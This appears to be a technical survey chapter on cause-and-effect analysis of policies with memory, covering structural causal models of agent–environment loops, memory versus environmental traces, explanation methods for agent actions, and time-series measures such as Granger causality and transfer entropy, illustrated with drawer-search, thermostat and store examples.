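# Cause and effect in the decisions of policies with memory

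## How a policy with memory and its environment act on each other

A policy is a rule by which a machine picks its actions. A policy with memory picks them using both current sensor readings and a stored summary of the past. Examples include recurrent neural networks, which pass an internal state from one step to the next, and language-model agents, which work from a running text called the context window. Explaining why such a policy did something requires a claim about cause and effect. This claim is harder to check than one about a policy that only reacts, because the policy's earlier actions have changed both its memory and its surroundings.

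In a simple case, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, had a two-armed robot search two cabinets of three drawers each for keys hidden in one drawer, and compared policies that received different amounts of past information. A policy that received only the current camera images tended to open and close the same drawer repeatedly, and it delivered the keys in 11.1% of trials. A policy that also received the frames in which a drawer had just opened searched without returning to drawers it had checked, and it delivered them in 33.3%. Each policy had 18 trials, so the difference is two successes against six, and the change in behaviour is better evidence than the change in percentages.

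Suppose the robot has pulled open the top left drawer and found nothing. The policy may have stored an image of the empty drawer. The drawer is also now open, so the current image differs from the earlier one. Either the stored image or the open drawer could be enough to send the robot to another drawer, and a recording of the run (its sequence of observations, memory states and actions) may look much the same whichever one caused the move. Once the robot pushes the drawer shut, only the stored image remains to influence its choice.

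### The loop as equations

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write the exchange between a policy and its surroundings as four dependencies. With a separate noise term for each, they are:

```
w_t = W( w_(t-1), a_(t-1), u^w_t )     environment state
o_t = O( w_t, u^o_t )                  observation
m_t = M( m_(t-1), o_t, u^m_t )         memory state
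a_t = A( m_t, u^a_t )                  action
```

The environment state w_t is the condition of the world outside the policy at step t, which the policy can access only through the observation o_t. The memory state m_t is what the policy carries from one step to the next. The u terms are independent chance influences, such as a drawer runner that sticks, grain in the camera image, or a random draw among possible actions. Equations like these, which each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise, form a structural causal model. Déletang and colleagues generate all the chance influences from a single random seed, so they can repeat a simulated run exactly or branch off from it at any step. The policy and its environment form a closed loop because actions change the environment, which then affects later actions.

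In these equations the memory state takes in the last observation but not the last action. For many policies that is wrong. Whatever a language-model agent writes goes into its context window, and the model rereads it at the next step whether or not anything in the world has reacted. The third equation then needs another input:

```
m_t = M( m_(t-1), a_(t-1), o_t, u^m_t )
```

If memory also depends directly on the previous action, the graph has another arrow, from a_(t-1) to m_t. Published models differ in whether they include it. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) does. *Higher coordination with less control* (2009) omits it from its graph to keep the memory's inputs and outputs distinct, but the graph's caption lists the previous action among the things memory depends on.

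Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, makes the action an input to the memory update, but a result proved in the paper implies that a deterministic policy does not need this arrow from action to memory. If the action is a fixed function of the memory state, the update can recompute it from the old memory state, so the policy behaves identically in every environment with or without the arrow. The argument does not apply when a policy draws its actions at random, as language-model agents commonly do. The old memory state then no longer determines the action, and without the arrow the policy would have to infer its own action from the consequences.

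The equivalence also holds only while the policy picks its own actions. If an experimenter overrides an action, a policy with the arrow stores the action that took place, while a policy without it continues as if its own choice had been carried out. Two policies that behave the same in every ordinary run can therefore behave differently in an experiment, so an analyst should determine whether the arrow exists before designing one.

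### Three steps, unrolled

Drawn with one node per variable, the loop is a circle in which everything is a cause of everything else. The remedy is to give each variable a separate node for each time step. In this unrolled graph all arrows run forward in time or within a step from world to observation to memory to action, and no path returns to its start. With steps 0, 1 and 2, the action a_0 (pulling open the top left drawer) reaches the action a_2 along paths such as these:

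| Path | In the drawer search |
|---|---|
| a_0 → m_1 → m_2 → a_2 | The policy stored the command to open the drawer and still holds it. This path needs the further arrow. |
| a_0 → w_1 → o_1 → m_1 → m_2 → a_2 | The camera showed the empty drawer at step 1, and the policy still holds that image. |
| a_0 → w_1 → w_2 → o_2 → m_2 → a_2 | The drawer is still open at step 2 and appears in the current image. |

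The action in between, a_1, adds more paths. There are three directed paths from a_0 to a_2 without the further arrow, each going first to w_1, and seven with it.

Every one of the seven ends in m_2 → a_2, since the policy acts on nothing but its memory state. It is therefore no use asking whether an influence "went through memory" in the sense of passing through m_2. What distinguishes the routes is how the influence crossed from step 1 to step 2: inside the policy, along m_1 → m_2, or outside it, along w_1 → w_2. (It can also cross by way of a_1, which the policy chose partly because of a_0.)

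Coarser graphs lose this distinction. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) draw a graph in which every action and every percept affects all later ones, with no node for memory. It has a direct arrow from a_0 to a_2. The graph suits their purpose of comparing theories of rational choice, but it can't show whether the robot moved on because of a stored image or an open drawer.

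### Memory inside the policy and traces outside it

Internal memory is what the policy itself carries forward, such as the state of a recurrent network or the text in a context window. An environmental trace is a lasting change in the world from which the policy can infer something about the past. The open drawer is a trace, and so is a file that an agent wrote earlier and can reopen.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give a strict version of the idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different observation occurred earlier. For example, if a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place, then whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded earlier. They prove that any history of two or more observations that contains an artifact can be shortened by one observation without losing any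 information about the next observation, so a policy in such an environment has less to store.

Their experiments also support this. Simulated agents learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, some with the shortest path visible and some without. A simple learner with 16 weights per action and a visible path collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path, though not every kind of path helped. The experiments varied the number of learned weights, not the size of a memory state, so the result bears more on how much capacity a policy needs than on how much information it carries from step to step.

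The definition also concerns earlier observations, not earlier actions. If all the drawers began closed, an open drawer guarantees that it was once closed, but not that the robot opened it. Where people or other machines share the room, a trace can be good evidence about the past but poor evidence about what the policy did.

Some actions leave no visible trace. In one task in *MessyMem* (2026), a robot searches three office drawer units and must later use the fact that the left one would not open because it was locked. A failed pull leaves the drawer looking as it did before. In *RecallFlow*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm touch each of three identical cups exactly once. The cups look alike when the robot has to choose, and policies without memory never succeeded at this task on the real robot.

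Researchers who want a task to depend on internal memory have to remove the traces that earlier actions leave in the environment. Mark and colleagues also had their robot put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. If the bowl had always started empty, a policy could have counted the handfuls by looking into it, so they emptied it only every two or three episodes while collecting demonstrations and started every test with three marshmallows inside. In a simulated version with lemons, each lemon became invisible when it touched the bowl, and the number on the table varied so that a policy could not rely on counting those left.

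Outside such designed tasks, it is safer to assume that traces exist. A trained policy will use whichever source of information made its training task easier. For example, Déletang and colleagues built a maze agent with no memory layer, and its position in the corridor preserved a cue it could no longer see. Good performance on a task that seems to need memory is therefore weak evidence of internal memory. The section "Intervening on the environment and on the policy's memory" covers experiments that distinguish internal memory from traces.

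### Seeing, doing and imagining

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) divides causal questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing questions are about how often one thing accompanies another in the record. Doing questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. This is an intervention, written do(X = x), and it deletes every arrow into X in the graph but keeps all the others. Imagining questions are counterfactual, about what would have happened in this particular run, with the same noise, if one thing had been different.

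One of their examples, a store with a manager who decides each morning whether to order stock, is small enough to work through at all three levels. Take only mornings when the store is empty. A hidden factor, which they label operation error, is present on nine days in ten, and on an empty morning the manager orders exactly when it is present. The next morning's stock follows from three steps:

1. The store is full if the manager ordered and empty if not.
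2. The hidden factor, if present, reverses that result.
3. A shift in demand, which occurs one day in ten, reverses it again.

The store is a toy model, but the answers are exact. What is the chance that the store will be full tomorrow if the manager does not order today?

- **Seeing.** In the record, no order means that the hidden factor was absent. Only a demand shift can then fill the store, so the probability is 0.1.
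- **Doing.** If someone forbids the order, the hidden factor is still present nine days in ten. The store ends up full when exactly one of the two reversals occurs: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
- **Imagining.** Take one recorded day on which the manager ordered and the store was empty the next morning. The order shows that the hidden factor was present, and the empty store then shows that demand did not shift. Keep both facts, take away the order, and the store would certainly have been full.

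The three questions concern the same action and outcome, but their answers are 0.1, 0.82 and 1. More data from the same record would not bring 0.1 closer to 0.82. Questions about policies with memory fall into the same three kinds. How often the robot skips a drawer after opening it is a question about seeing. Whether it would skip a drawer that an experimenter had opened is a question about doing. Whether it would have gone to the right-hand cabinet in Tuesday's run if it had not tried the top left drawer is a counterfactual question.

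### Confounders, mediators, colliders and faithfulness

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them vary together even when neither affects the other. The hidden factor in the store is a confounder because it affects both the order and the next day's stock. Déletang and colleagues demonstrated confounding with an agent they trained in mazes where a reward pill always lay to the left on a sand floor and to the right on grass. When the pill was on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996, as if it were following the pill. Under an intervention that set the pill's side independently of the floor, that probability was 0.536, close to chance, because the agent had been following the floor.

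A mediator is a variable on the path from cause to effect, such as the stored image that links opening a drawer to moving on to the next. A collider is a common effect of two variables. It does not create an association between them, but one appears when an analyst looks only at cases where the collider has a given value. Suppose a third of the drawers are locked, and the robot pulls half of all drawers, chosen by coin toss. Whether a drawer is pulled is then unrelated to whether it is locked, and both affect whether it stays closed. But among the drawers still closed afterwards, all of those the robot pulled are locked, compared with a third of those it did not pull.

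Many methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, which means that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent, so no influences cancel exactly. The store example violates this assumption. On empty mornings in the record, the chance of a full store the next day is 0.1 after an order and 0.1 without one, so an analyst would conclude that ordering has no effect. Under intervention, the figures are 0.18 and 0.82. The influences cancel in the record because the hidden factor both prompts the order and undoes its result. They do not cancel on full mornings. A policy that is good at holding some quantity steady routinely produces near-cancellations, so the problem is not limited to this example (see "Why a good controller hides its own causal links, and how added noise reveals them").

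Which of these roles a variable has depends on the question. In a closed loop, a single environment state can fill all of them. Let w_t indicate whether the top left drawer is open.

- It is a mediator of the last action's effect: pulling the handle leads the robot to reach inside because the drawer came open (a_(t-1) → w_t → o_t → m_t → a_t).
- It is a confounder of the next action and its result: an open drawer makes the robot reach in, and it also makes the keys reachable (w_t → a_t by way of o_t and m_t, and w_t → w_(t+1)).
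- It is a collider of the last action and a hidden condition, because whether the drawer is open depends on both the pull and the lock.

The stock level in the store occupies the same three positions, with yesterday's order as the past action and demand as the hidden condition.

To estimate the effect of reaching in, an analyst should compare only cases in which the drawer was in the same state. Otherwise, the open drawer gets counted as an effect of reaching. But this comparison removes whatever the earlier pull achieved by opening the drawer. It also makes the pull correlated with the lock, which affects every later pull as well. It is clear whether to hold the drawer's state fixed when estimating the effect of one action at a time, but neither holding it fixed nor ignoring it gives the right answer for the joint effect of both actions.

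## Choosing the causal question and drawing the graph

In the drawer search, the robot opens the top left drawer, finds it empty and reaches for the drawer below. Someone who asks why it did that could mean any of four questions, and evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

| Question | In the drawer search | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present input: what did the policy act on? | Was it the current image or the stored one? | Change one input, keep the others, and run the policy for a single step. |
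| Past event: what earlier event made the difference? | Would the robot have reached for the lower drawer if it had never opened the top one? | Change the event, then let policy and environment run on together, in a simulator or in new trials. |
| Route: how did that event reach the action? | Did opening the drawer matter because of the stored image or because the drawer stayed open? | Change the event, but keep either the memory or the environment as it was. |
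| Outcome: which action produced the final result? | Did the robot run out of time because it started with the left cabinet? | Change the action and run on to the end, many times if chance plays a part. |

The present-input question takes the least work to answer, since it needs only the policy and one step. Its answer can be correct without telling the questioner what they wanted to know. For example, "Because the top drawer was open" is true whether the robot or a cleaner opened it. The answer to the outcome question also depends on things the policy had no part in, such as where someone hid the keys. "Replaying a run from an earlier step" covers blame for a failed run.

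Each question also needs an alternative action for comparison. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) calls the action to be explained the fact and the alternative the foil. If the foil is opening the top left drawer again, the stored image of an empty drawer may be the whole answer. If the foil is crossing to the right-hand cabinet, that image explains little, but the distance to the cabinet may explain a lot.

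### Why the direction of an arrow can be in doubt

The code fixes the order within a step, so anyone with access to it can check whether m_t comes before a_t without a statistical test. Doubts about causal direction arise because analysts often work with other variables, recorded at other times.

For example, a self-driving car's control loop might run ten times a second while its log keeps one row per minute, so each row averages 600 steps. An analyst defines "caution" as the share of the minute the car spent braking and "traffic density" as the average number of vehicles within 100 metres. Dense traffic makes the car brake, and braking bunches up the vehicles behind it, which raises the density. Both effects occur many times within a single row, so the analyst can't tell from the row which came first.

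```
Summary graph     density ⇄ caution

Unrolled graph    D_0 → C_0 → D_1 → C_1 → D_2 → C_2
                  D_0 → D_1 → D_2
                  C_0 → C_1 → C_2
```

A summary graph has one node per quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another if the first affects the second at any delay. Unrolling removes the cycle, as in the drawer search. But the summary graph omits the delays, so it is the same whether braking takes one step or fifty to affect traffic. Unrolling the minute averages still leaves a cycle, because influence runs both ways within each minute, so the steps of the graph have to be as short as the steps of the loop.

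Averages also make interventions ambiguous. Braking for 10% of a minute could mean one six-second stop or sixty taps of a tenth of a second each. Drivers behind would react differently to each pattern, so "the effect of caution on density" has no single value until someone specifies how to bring the caution about.

Asynchronous logs can also put cause and effect in the wrong order. If the logger receives commands immediately but images only after compression, an image can have a later timestamp than the command it prompted.

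With several agents, two cars may slow down in the same step without either causing the other to do so, because both are responding to what they saw a moment earlier. An agent may also act on what it expects another agent to do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle that stops to let an autonomous car merge, and the autonomous car merges because the vehicle has stopped. The stop depends on the expected merge, not the actual one, so a graph with a single node for "merging" would show a cycle where there is none.

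It therefore makes sense to draw the graph with one time step per pass through the loop and include every arrow that can be read from the code. Statistical tests, covered in "Inferring the direction of influence from recorded time series", are for the arrows that remain uncertain.

### Two routes that cancel

Even when every arrow is known, the past-event question and the route question can have answers that seem to conflict. Take a policy that regulates the temperature of a room:

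```
w_1 = w_0 + 0.8 a_0
m_1 = a_0
a_1 = −0.5 w_1 + 0.4 m_1
```

Here w is the number of degrees above the target and a is the heating adjustment, with negative values for cooling. The policy corrects half of the current error and repeats 40% of its last adjustment.

In a linear system, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on it. The effect of a_0 on a_1 is 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 through the environment and 1 × 0.4 = +0.4 through memory, so the total effect is 0. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives a_1 = −0.5 w_0, because the a_0 terms cancel.

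Suppose in a recorded run the room started 2 degrees too warm and the policy chose a_0 = −1. An experimenter repeats the run but sets a_0 = 0, an increase of one unit.

| Experiment | w_1 | m_1 | a_1 | Change in a_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run, a_0 = −1 | 1.2 | −1 | −1.0 | |
| Set a_0 = 0 and let everything follow | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Set a_0 = 0 but hold the temperature at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
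| Set a_0 = 0 but hold the memory at −1 | 2.0 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The first adjustment made no difference to the second, although the policy responded to the first along two routes. An analyst who ran only the experiment with a total effect of 0 might wrongly conclude that the policy has no memory of its actions.

An experimenter can easily run one of these experiments by mistake. Suppose a technician disconnects the cooler to see what the policy would do without its first adjustment, but the policy still stores the command it sent. The memory stays at −1 while the room stays at 2 degrees. She intended to measure the total effect but has measured only the environment route.

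A log of ordinary runs is worse. Suppose the policy started with an empty memory and no noise, so that a_0 = −0.5 w_0. Then a_1 equals a_0 in every run, so the two are perfectly correlated even though the total effect of a_0 on a_1 is zero. The starting temperature is a confounder because it sets both adjustments. A regression on the log also cannot separate the routes through w_1 and m_1, because these two variables always change in the same proportion (1.2 to −1).

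Effects along different routes need not add up as they do here. In the drawer search, the stored image and the open drawer may each be enough to make the robot search elsewhere. Shutting the drawer alone then doesn't change the robot's choice, because the image remains, and erasing the image alone doesn't change it either, because the drawer is still open. But if the robot had never opened the drawer, there would be no stored image or open drawer, and it might well have opened that drawer next. Testing the routes one at a time can therefore miss a real effect, as can testing only the total.

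### What explanation frameworks assume about memory

Several research groups have built general methods for explaining the actions of such agents. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early one, the action influence model. This is a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. In the paper's main example, an agent plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables. The researchers draw the graph by hand and fit the equations by regression while the agent trains.

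To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards at the end of the graph and keeps only the first and last links. To explain why the agent did not take a different action, it compares two of these chains, one for each action. For example, the explanation for building supply depots rather than barracks is that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

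Madumal and colleagues checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II but only 56.9% in a walking task with continuous actions, because the model does not handle continuous actions properly. They also had 120 people watch the agent and then predict its next moves for up to 16 points. People who saw the causal explanations averaged 10.90, against 8.53 for those who saw none. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, but the difference was still significant when that answer earned nothing. Trust in the agent did not rise significantly.

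All the arrows in an action influence model lead away from the action. The model has no equation for how the policy chooses, so it cannot show which input or past event the policy acted on. Instead, it explains an action by its purpose. People seem to want this kind of explanation. In a follow-up study, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants wrote 240 explanations of agent behaviour, and most of these referred to a future action that the current one made possible. But a likely consequence explains a choice only if training or planning selected the action for that consequence. The follow-up does use a recurrent network to learn which later actions an earlier one makes possible, but this puts memory in the explanation tool, not in the policy it explains.

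*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) uses causal graphs whose arrows lead to the agent's action. It assumes a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent sees the full current state and chance determines what follows each action. One graph has three layers: the separate features of the state, the full state they form, and the action a fixed policy takes there. Another represents the calculation that produced the policy, with rewards and transition probabilities as possible causes. This second graph is of little use for a neural network, because the network contains no readable list of rewards and probabilities to change.

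Their definition of a cause, which they take from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, can handle the drawer case. A feature is a weak cause of an action if the two conditions below hold for some set of other features, called the witness set, and some values given to them:

1. With the witness set at those values, changing the feature changes the action.
2. With the feature left as it was, the action stays the same, even if some or all of the witness set takes those values.

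The stored image qualifies as a cause, with the drawer as its witness set. The robot still moves on if the drawer is shut, but not if the image is also erased. The open drawer qualifies in the same way, with the image as its witness set. A feature's responsibility is 1 / (1 + the size of the witness set), so each gets 1/2.

The 2025 journal version adds an algorithm, MeanRESP, that averages such scores over many possible witness sets. In one demonstration, a robot on a grid moves left with two steps remaining before it breaks down. The time to failure has the highest score, 0.85, followed by the robot's location at 0.68. This is a sensible answer to the present-input question, since the robot would break down on the direct route to a nearby goal. But only two steps remained because of the robot's earlier moves, and the analysis does not trace the counter back to them.

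Nashed and colleagues say that the framework can explain why an action was chosen but not why an action with uncertain results turned out as it did. In a study of roughly 200 people, participants preferred its explanations to those of older methods that used the same kind of information. This is evidence that people find the explanations helpful, but it does not show whether a learned policy used the features they named. The results also depend on how causes are defined. Across four test environments, different ways of scoring causes disagreed on roughly 10 to 20% of the top-ranked features.

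For a policy with memory, the assumption that the action depends only on the current state is false if "state" means the condition of the room. Such a policy can act differently in two identical rooms if its memory differs. If we count memory as part of the state, the policy becomes a function of the pair (w_t, m_t) and the definitions apply again.

The repair creates practical problems. A learned m_t is usually a list of numbers without names, and "unit 212 was at 0.7" explains nothing. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million subsets, but 256 memory units have more than 10^77, so an exhaustive search over sets of causes becomes impossible. The sampling version of MeanRESP avoids this search and never returns a false cause under its own definition, but it can miss real ones. Changing units one at a time also produces memory states that no actual history would produce, and the policy's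 response to those may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Nashed and colleagues mention partially observable problems, where memory matters most, only as a possible application in theory.

The context window of a language-model agent is easier to work with, because an experimenter can delete a sentence and see what changes. But the sentence may affect the model in ways a human reader would not expect from its meaning.

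Gyevnar and colleagues avoid the problem of unnamed memory units by letting each agent's action depend on its whole history of observations. They also do without a fixed graph. In traffic, they argue, a graph that covered every relevant factor would be too large to be useful and would need frequent rebuilding as the situation changed. Their method, CEMA, needs only a model that can simulate what happens next:

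1. Go back to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate many possible continuations (100 in their tests), in some of which the car takes the action.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the action from features such as "vehicle 1 decelerates", and rank the features by their weights.

To find an action's purpose, CEMA compares the average rewards in simulations with and without the action. In one scenario, the autonomous car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. CEMA gives the shorter time to the goal as the purpose and the other vehicle's slowing as the cause, which matches human experts' explanation. It still found the main causes with 20 vehicles and 180 features. The planner under test chooses its actions by simulating their rewards, so a statement of purpose is well founded here, though it might not be for a trained network.

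Gyevnar and colleagues also ran into the problem of summarised variables. A feature can favour the action early in a simulation and count against it later, and averaging over the whole simulation can make the two effects cancel out. They therefore split each simulation into the time before the action starts and the time from then on.

In the later segment of the lane-change example, the feature with the largest weight is that the other vehicle is "slower than us", which depends on the autonomous car's own speed. A car that changes lanes to get past will tend to be faster than the vehicle it passes, so part of the association could arise because the lane change affects the feature, rather than the reverse.

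The starting point of the simulations also limits which causes CEMA can find. When looking for causes among other vehicles, CEMA starts the simulations at the beginning of the car's previous action. Everything before that is identical in all 100 simulations, so it cannot correlate with anything. If a policy kept its distance from a vehicle because it had observed that vehicle swerve two minutes earlier, the swerve would not appear in the ranking. Starting the simulations earlier would include the swerve, but fewer of them would reach the action being explained.

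People rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best explanations written by other participants, and their trust rose slightly after they saw explanations. Like the other user studies, this one provides evidence about how well explanations communicate.

### Tracing an action back through memory

The most direct attempt to follow causes through a policy's memory uses very small policies. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated agents that catch or avoid falling blocks. Each agent has a network of at most eight on-off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes that can carry memory. With so few nodes, they could tabulate the probability of every transition between network states and compute causes exactly.

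They look for the cause of a motor state y among the states x that groups of nodes had one step earlier. In simplified form, the causal strength of a candidate is

```
α = log2( p(x | y) / p_cut(x | y) )
```

where p_cut is the same probability after splitting x and y into parts and treating the parts as unrelated, using the split that makes the least difference. The candidate with the highest α is the actual cause. In one example, the state of one sensor and one hidden node caused a motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The other sensor had a connection to that motor but was no part of the cause. It did contribute at a later step, when the agent made the same move, so a wiring diagram would not have been enough to explain either move.

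The researchers then repeat the calculation for those causes, going back up to 15 steps or until only sensors remain. They measure how far an action was "caused from within" by the "hidden ratio", the share of causal strength that belongs to hidden nodes.

They compared a baseline task with two harder versions. The hidden ratio was higher when agents had only one sensor, as expected, since they had to remember what they could not see at once. It stayed close to the baseline when agents had both sensors but more block sizes to tell apart. In both harder versions, the causal chains were longer and more varied. The one-sensor result comes mainly from the successful agents, and only 11 of 50 evolved populations passed 80% of trials.

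The hidden ratio is a rough measure because it divides a cause's strength equally among its nodes, regardless of how much each contributed. If a cause consists of one sensor and two hidden nodes, the hidden nodes are assigned two thirds of its strength. The trace also stays inside the agent, so a sensor reading counts as external even when the agent produced it by moving under the block a step earlier. An agent that used its own position as a reminder would therefore appear to be driven by its surroundings. Past actions also cannot directly influence memory in this design, because the motors reset before each update. The measure can show that an action depended on something inside the agent, but in a closed loop it cannot show how much the agent's own past contributed.

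Juel and colleagues leave open whether the causes of a cause are themselves causes of the final action. If a cause must make a difference to its effect, the heating example shows that they need not be. The first adjustment affects both the temperature and the memory, and both affect the second adjustment, yet changing the first adjustment leaves the second at −1.0. A backward trace through memory would still include the first adjustment in the history of the second. To find out whether it made a difference, an analyst has to change it and run the system forward.

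## Inferring the direction of influence from recorded time series

Often an analyst has only a log of past runs and cannot rerun the system with changes. Several statistical methods are designed to infer the direction of influence from such a log, mostly from the order of events. Economists, neuroscientists and climate researchers use them on systems that are hard to experiment on. Policies with memory are particularly hard for these methods because memory holds information about the past, and sometimes about the future, so one logged variable can predict another without affecting it.

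One small example will serve for most of the methods. A policy keeps a running estimate of the outdoor temperature, which it cannot influence:

```
w_(t+1) = 0.9 w_t + noise                temperature
m_(t+1) = 0.5 m_t + 0.5 w_t + noise      memory state
```

Here w is the number of degrees above the seasonal average. At each step the memory keeps half of its old value and adds half of the latest temperature. The two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. The only arrow between the variables runs from temperature to memory, so a working method should find only that arrow.

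### Granger causality

X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves a prediction of Y that already uses the past of Y. The idea came from Norbert Wiener, and the economist Clive Granger turned it into a test:

1. Choose how many past steps (lags) to use.
2. Fit a regression that predicts Y from its own past and the past of any other logged variables. This is the restricted model.
3. Fit a second regression that also uses the past of X. This is the unrestricted model.
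4. Compare the variances of the two models' prediction errors, and test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.
5. Swap X and Y and repeat.

```
F_GC = (restricted error variance − unrestricted error variance) / unrestricted error variance
```

If both directions pass, the analyst infers feedback.

*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) defines Granger causality relative to a set of observed variables. Adding a variable to the log can therefore create or remove an inferred link even though the system hasn't changed. To interpret such a link as cause and effect, an analyst must assume that the log includes every common cause and that sampling is fast enough for causes to appear in earlier rows than their effects. The usual version also assumes linear relations and statistics that stay constant over time, which rules out a policy that is still learning.

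Even with a complete log, the result can depend on which rows the analyst uses. If some random disturbance is added to the room in the previous section's heating example, where the policy's two routes cancel, a regression of each adjustment on the previous row's temperature and adjustment gives a coefficient of 0 on the previous adjustment. But the policy read the current temperature before it acted. Replacing the previous temperature with that reading changes the coefficient to 0.4, the strength of the memory route. A standard Granger test uses only earlier rows, so it would not detect this route.

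### How correlation weakens the Granger measure

In the temperature example, Granger causality finds the right arrow but gives it a low score. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive how low. They compare it with a response measure, which is the variance that typical fluctuations of the source produce in the receiver one step later, divided by the variance of the receiver's noise. With c as the coefficient on the source:

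```
F_response = c² × var(source) / var(receiver noise)
```

The temperature has variance 1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, so the response measure is 0.5² × 5.26 = 1.32.

The Granger measure is smaller because the restricted model partly makes up for the missing temperature. The memory m_t reflects earlier temperatures, and the temperature changes slowly, so m_t is a fair guide to w_t. Without w_t, the regression gives m_t a coefficient of 0.86 instead of the true 0.5. Its extra error comes only from the part of w_t that m_t cannot predict. If ρ is the correlation between m_t and w_t, that part has variance (1 − ρ²) × var(w), and therefore:

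```
F_GC = F_response × (1 − ρ²)
```

To find ρ, set the variances and the covariance equal from one step to the next:

```
cov(m, w) = 0.45 cov(m, w) + 0.45 × 5.26                  →  4.31
var(m)    = 0.25 var(m) + 0.25 × 5.26 + 0.5 × 4.31 + 1    →  5.96
ρ²        = 4.31² / (5.96 × 5.26)                         =  0.59
F_GC      = 1.32 × (1 − 0.59)                             =  0.54
```

The Granger measure has lost 59% of the response. Longer histories can only lower the measure further, because the restricted model can then reconstruct more of the missing source. In this example, using the whole history of m lowers it only slightly, from 0.538 to 0.531.

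This example has no feedback, since the memory never affects the temperature. Cattafesta and colleagues also prove a general inequality that allows arrows in both directions. For a source s, a receiver r and other logged variables o:

```
F_GC(s → r, given o)  ≤  F_GC(s → r)  ≤  F_response(s → r)
```

For a single source variable, the share lost on the left is the R² from a regression of the source on the receiver and all the other variables. The losses can be large in real data. The researchers fitted a linear model to brain scans of ten resting people, with brain regions grouped into eight networks. The Granger measure averaged 39.4% below the response measure when they conditioned only on the receiving network, and 73.0% below when they also conditioned on all the others.

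For policies, the inequality matters most when the memory is the source. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the memory state affects the next action, and the log also contains the environment state. If the environment predicts 99% of the memory's variance, the Granger measure is 1% of the response measure. The analyst would need a log roughly a hundred times as long to detect the link with the same confidence. If the memory is an exact function of the logged environment, the measure is zero, even if the policy acts on nothing but its memory. A policy whose memory tracks its surroundings accurately will therefore look like one without memory. (Control can also remove correlations by a different mechanism, which the next section covers.)

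Dividing the Granger measure by 1 − ρ² recovers the response measure in the two-variable case, but it magnifies any error in the estimated correlation, by a factor of 100 when ρ² is 0.99. The accuracy of the response measure also depends on the accuracy of the fitted coefficients. In a simulation of sound waves by Cattafesta and colleagues, sensor noise of 30% reduced the estimated response from 124 to 3.9 until they corrected for it. The inequality also assumes that the log contains every variable in the system. If some are missing, the fitted coefficients absorb their influence, and the Granger measure can be above or below the true response.

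### Transfer entropy and directed information

Transfer entropy replaces prediction error with information. It measures how many bits the past of X adds about the present of Y, once the past of Y is known:

```
T(X → Y) = I( past of X ; Y_t | past of Y )
```

Here I is conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when X's past and Y_t are independent given Y's past. Unlike a linear regression, transfer entropy can detect the gap's influence on a policy that brakes whenever the gap to the next car changes quickly in either direction. If all variables are jointly Gaussian, transfer entropy equals ½ log2(1 + F_GC), where F_GC is the Granger measure, so the correlation penalty applies to it too. In the temperature example, transfer entropy is 0.31 bits, while the same formula applied to the response measure gives 0.61 bits.

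The direct way to infer the direction of influence is to sort the recorded values into bins and count how often each combination occurs, which takes a lot of data. To check their formula on two variables with a single lag, Cattafesta and colleagues simulated ten million steps and used 128 × 128 × 32 bins, or more than half a million cells. A policy with memory requires even more data because it may respond to something it observed long ago. Even if both signals are binary, ten lags of each plus the present value of Y give 2^21 combinations, about two million. An analyst who uses fewer lags cannot detect a response to an event that came before the earliest lag, unless later rows contain some trace of that event.

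Common approximations of transfer entropy are unreliable. Das and ten Wolde (2025), in *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling*, developed a simulation method that estimates it without systematic error and used the method to check three approximations. A Gaussian formula was accurate for a linear system but failed for a nonlinear one. A nearest-neighbour estimator and an approximation that used only a single past step also had large systematic errors. Their method needs the system's equations, so it suits a simulated policy better than a log from an unknown one.

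Directed information is a close relative that adds up the information over a whole run. James Massey defined it in 1990 for communication channels with feedback. Because it can include the present value of the source, it fits the order within a control step, where the policy observes first and then acts:

```
observations → actions:   sum over t of  I( o_1 … o_t ; a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1) )
actions → observations:   sum over t of  I( a_1 … a_(t−1) ; o_t | o_1 … o_(t−1) )
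```

The two sums add up to the ordinary mutual information between the observation and action sequences, so an analyst can split their total association into a part that runs through the policy and a part that runs through the environment.

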